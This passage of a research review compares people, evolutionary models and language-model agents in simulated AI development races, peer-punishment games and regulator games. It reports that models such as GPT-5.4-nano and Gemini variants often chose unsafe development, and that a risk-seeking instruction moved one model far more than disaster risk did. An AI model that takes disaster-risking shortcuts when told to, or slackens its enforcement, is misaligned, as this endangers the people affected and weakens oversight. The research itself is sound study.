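From the second round on, people made unsafe choices 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk. By contrast, the evolutionary model predicts a fall from 98 per cent at the lower risk to 2 per cent at the higher when players rely heavily on earnings to decide whom to copy.

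The model's predictions fit the data better if players copy higher earners only weakly and often try strategies at random. But this supports the model only modestly, because players who choose almost at random will be unsafe about half the time whatever the risk.

People may also have responded so little to the higher risk because a player can win by cutting corners only once. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who does so in nine rounds wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, this player's risk is only 10 per cent, so their expected score is about 99 points instead of 59. A comparison of only always-safe (AS) and always-unsafe (AU) developers leaves out this option.

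Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent treatment after behaviour in the first two differed from the model's predictions. People were unsafe 64 per cent of the time in this treatment, significantly more than in the other two. However, 69 per cent of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent at a risk of 60 per cent and 43 per cent at 90 per cent. The differences between treatments are not significant in regressions that control for nationality and other personal characteristics.

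### Responding to the rival and to falling behind

The other findings are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after seeing the planned tests fail. The clearest is that people tended to work unsafely after their rival had done so. In a simple regression, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4.

The size of this effect depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han had originally planned to use a type of regression that allows for general differences between pairs. In a regression of this type, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.3 if the player had just worked safely, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

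Matching an unsafe rival can also earn a player more points. Even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player whose rival is always unsafe expects 6.8 points from always being unsafe and 5.4 from always being safe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. The table shows how the odds of an unsafe choice changed for each step a player was behind, according to the most detailed regression.

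| What the players did in the previous round | Change in odds per step behind |
|---|---|
| Both worked safely | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both worked unsafely | −19% |

The effect in the first row is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant without the player's first-round choice in the regression. Falling behind has no significant effect in simpler regressions that estimate one effect for all four situations.

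These estimates could also understate the effect. People who are inclined to work unsafely tend to get ahead, which makes leaders look more reckless even if falling behind encourages everyone to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the associations don't establish what caused people's choices.

Players who fall behind can have a reason other than fear to choose unsafe work. If they are too far behind to catch up, it earns them 1.4 points more per round and carries no risk, because only winners can suffer a disaster. This rule, which the evolutionary models share, may therefore explain part of the effect.

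### Could slowing a rival provoke it?

In the experiment, people who fell behind sometimes worked unsafely more often. Peer punishment slows developers that work unsafely, so it could provoke the behaviour it is meant to stop. This is an inference, since nobody in the experiment could punish. The evolutionary models can't produce such an effect, because their AU developers never change their behaviour during a race.

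The table suggests that the danger is greatest after punishment has brought a developer back to safe work. The developer is then still behind a safe rival, and in that situation being one step behind would raise a 50 per cent chance of unsafe work to about 57 per cent. Just after a developer has been unsafe, which is when a punisher acts, being behind went with slightly less unsafe work, if anything.

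A punisher may also lead its rival to work more safely, because it always works safely itself and people tended to match their rival's last move. In the most detailed regression, being two steps behind after both players worked safely raised the odds of unsafe work about as much as an unsafe move by the rival did. A small slowdown might therefore do little harm.

A severe slowdown would be riskier because it could leave a developer with no chance of winning, and so no reason to take precautions under the rules of this game. A fine on race earnings avoids this problem because it doesn't change a developer's position in the race. A regulator could also let a developer regain some of its lost progress once it worked safely again.

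### When people punish cooperators

The race models assume that only safe developers punish and that they punish only unsafe ones. Experiments with people suggest that punishment can encourage cooperation, but also show that people sometimes punish those who cooperate.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes the design Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter used in 2008. Groups of four played ten rounds of a game with a shared pot. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. In one version, players could then pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group.

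Fehr and Gächter found in 2002 that people will pay to punish free-riders and that this increases cooperation. According to Teo, punishment in these experiments raised average contributions in the final round from about 3 tokens to about 15. But Herrmann and colleagues found that some people also punished high contributors, and that this varied between societies. One possible explanation is that free-riders take revenge on the cooperators who punished them.

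Retaliation would make peer punishment much less effective in the AI race. If punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 and its target by 1, and an AU developer retaliates in the same way, each loses 1.3 in speed. The AU developer still advances 0.2 steps per round, while the punisher goes backwards. With the standard numbers, punishers are then risk-dominant over AU only when the disaster risk is above about 0.5, instead of at every level of risk as they are without retaliation.

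A safe developer could also gain by slowing a safe rival. With the same speeds, it would win the whole prize and earn about 73 per round instead of 51. If both did this, neither would ever finish. Players in Herrmann and colleagues' game win no such prize for punishing a cooperator, so the temptation to harm one could be stronger in the race.

This is a reason to prefer a regulator to peer punishment, since a regulator isn't competing for the prize. If developers punished each other instead, they would need a reliable way to check that a rival had been unsafe before slowing it down.

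### How language models differ from people

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares people's choices in this experiment with those of seven language models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Five of these are smaller or faster versions rather than their companies' most capable systems, although the paper's subtitle calls the models "frontier".

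In the first five rounds, the average share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. The share was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

The next table shows how often players worked unsafely at each maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
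|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, main setting | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

None of these language models shows the sharp change that the evolutionary model predicts between risks of 60 and 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5, which isn't in the table, responded more strongly to risk than any of them. It nearly always worked unsafely at a risk of 10 per cent and almost never did at 90 per cent. Its overall rate of unsafe work, 33 per cent, suggests that it also worked safely at 60 per cent. If so, it chose whatever earned the pair the most in total at each risk level, perhaps partly because its rival was another copy of itself.

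Players with similar averages can behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices 54 per cent of the time, about as often as people, but in a statistical analysis its rival's last move was of little use in predicting those choices. For people, that move was by far the best predictor of the five analysed. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was race position. A slowdown might therefore affect one AI agent's safety choices but have little effect on another's.

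People also varied more than most of the language models. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, they found 11 common patterns, and people used all of them. But 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe patterns.

Instructions often influenced the models more than the risk of disaster did. The researchers told some models how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Changing this description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking increased GPT-5.4-nano's share of unsafe choices by 98 percentage points. Raising the maximum disaster risk from 10 to 90 per cent changed that share by only about 1 point. Sanctions that alter an AI agent's payoffs could therefore fail if the agent is instructed to take risks.

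It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent of questions about expected earnings. People had to pass a comprehension test before playing.

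### Races with more than two language models

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, but only with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. All the players in a race were copies of the same model. The table shows each model's average rates of unsafe work.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

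Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew. This is evidence against the evolutionary prediction that more competitors widen the dilemma zone, but it is weak because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions.

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe much more often in three-player races than in the separate two-player races, but the extra competitor may not be the cause, because the multiplayer races had no matching two-player condition.

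Falling behind had no consistent effect here either. Without a description of the executive's attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano worked unsafely 20 per cent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when in last place. With the most risk-seeking descriptions, it worked unsafely more often when leading or tied (63 per cent) than when in last place (50 per cent). This may be because players who often worked unsafely had already taken the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices depended little on its position.

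### Language models that can punish or face a regulator

Other studies let language models use sanctions, though outside a race. In Teo's simulations, groups of Qwen 2.5 models played the game with the shared pot, and a player could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another. Punishment increased contributions in the experiments with people, but here final-round contributions were 0.3 to 2.3 tokens lower with punishment than without it, depending on model size.

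Some of the models punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest punished low contributors more. The models showed little sign of revenge, since being punished in one round barely predicted whom or how much they punished in the next. Teo treats the results on whom the models punished as tentative because they changed with model size and the wording of the instructions.

Language models also seem to prefer rewards. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of a model choose each round between joining a group that allowed punishments and rewards or one that didn't. A punishment cost 1 token and took 3 from its target, while a reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient only 1. People in an earlier experiment punished 1.66 times as much as they rewarded, while the ratio for the models ranged from 0 to 0.88.

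GPT-4o never punished in these games but contributed nearly 14 of its 20 tokens on average. OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through problems step by step before answering, contributed only about 5. Rewards that only transfer tokens did not prevent cooperation in these games, although similar rewards have almost no effect in the race model.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) added a regulator in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, with copies of GPT-4o or Mistral Large playing the user, the developer and the regulator. Safe development reduced the developer's payoff by 0.5, and a strict regulator fined unsafe developers 1.5. If the user adopted the AI system, the developer therefore earned more from safe development than from unsafe development under a strict regulator, and less under a lenient one.

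Buscemi and colleagues varied the reward that the regulator received for catching an unsafe developer but kept the fine the same, so the study can't show whether larger fines deter more unsafe work. When users didn't know the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o regulators tended to enforce the rules more often as the reward increased. But a higher reward did not reliably make developers safer. In games of ten rounds, GPT-4o regulators and developers both mostly followed the rules at first, but did so less over time.

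Regulators played by Mistral Large were more lenient when enforcement was expensive and the other players already behaved well. Inspectors who are paid by bounty become similarly complacent in Bova and colleagues' model.
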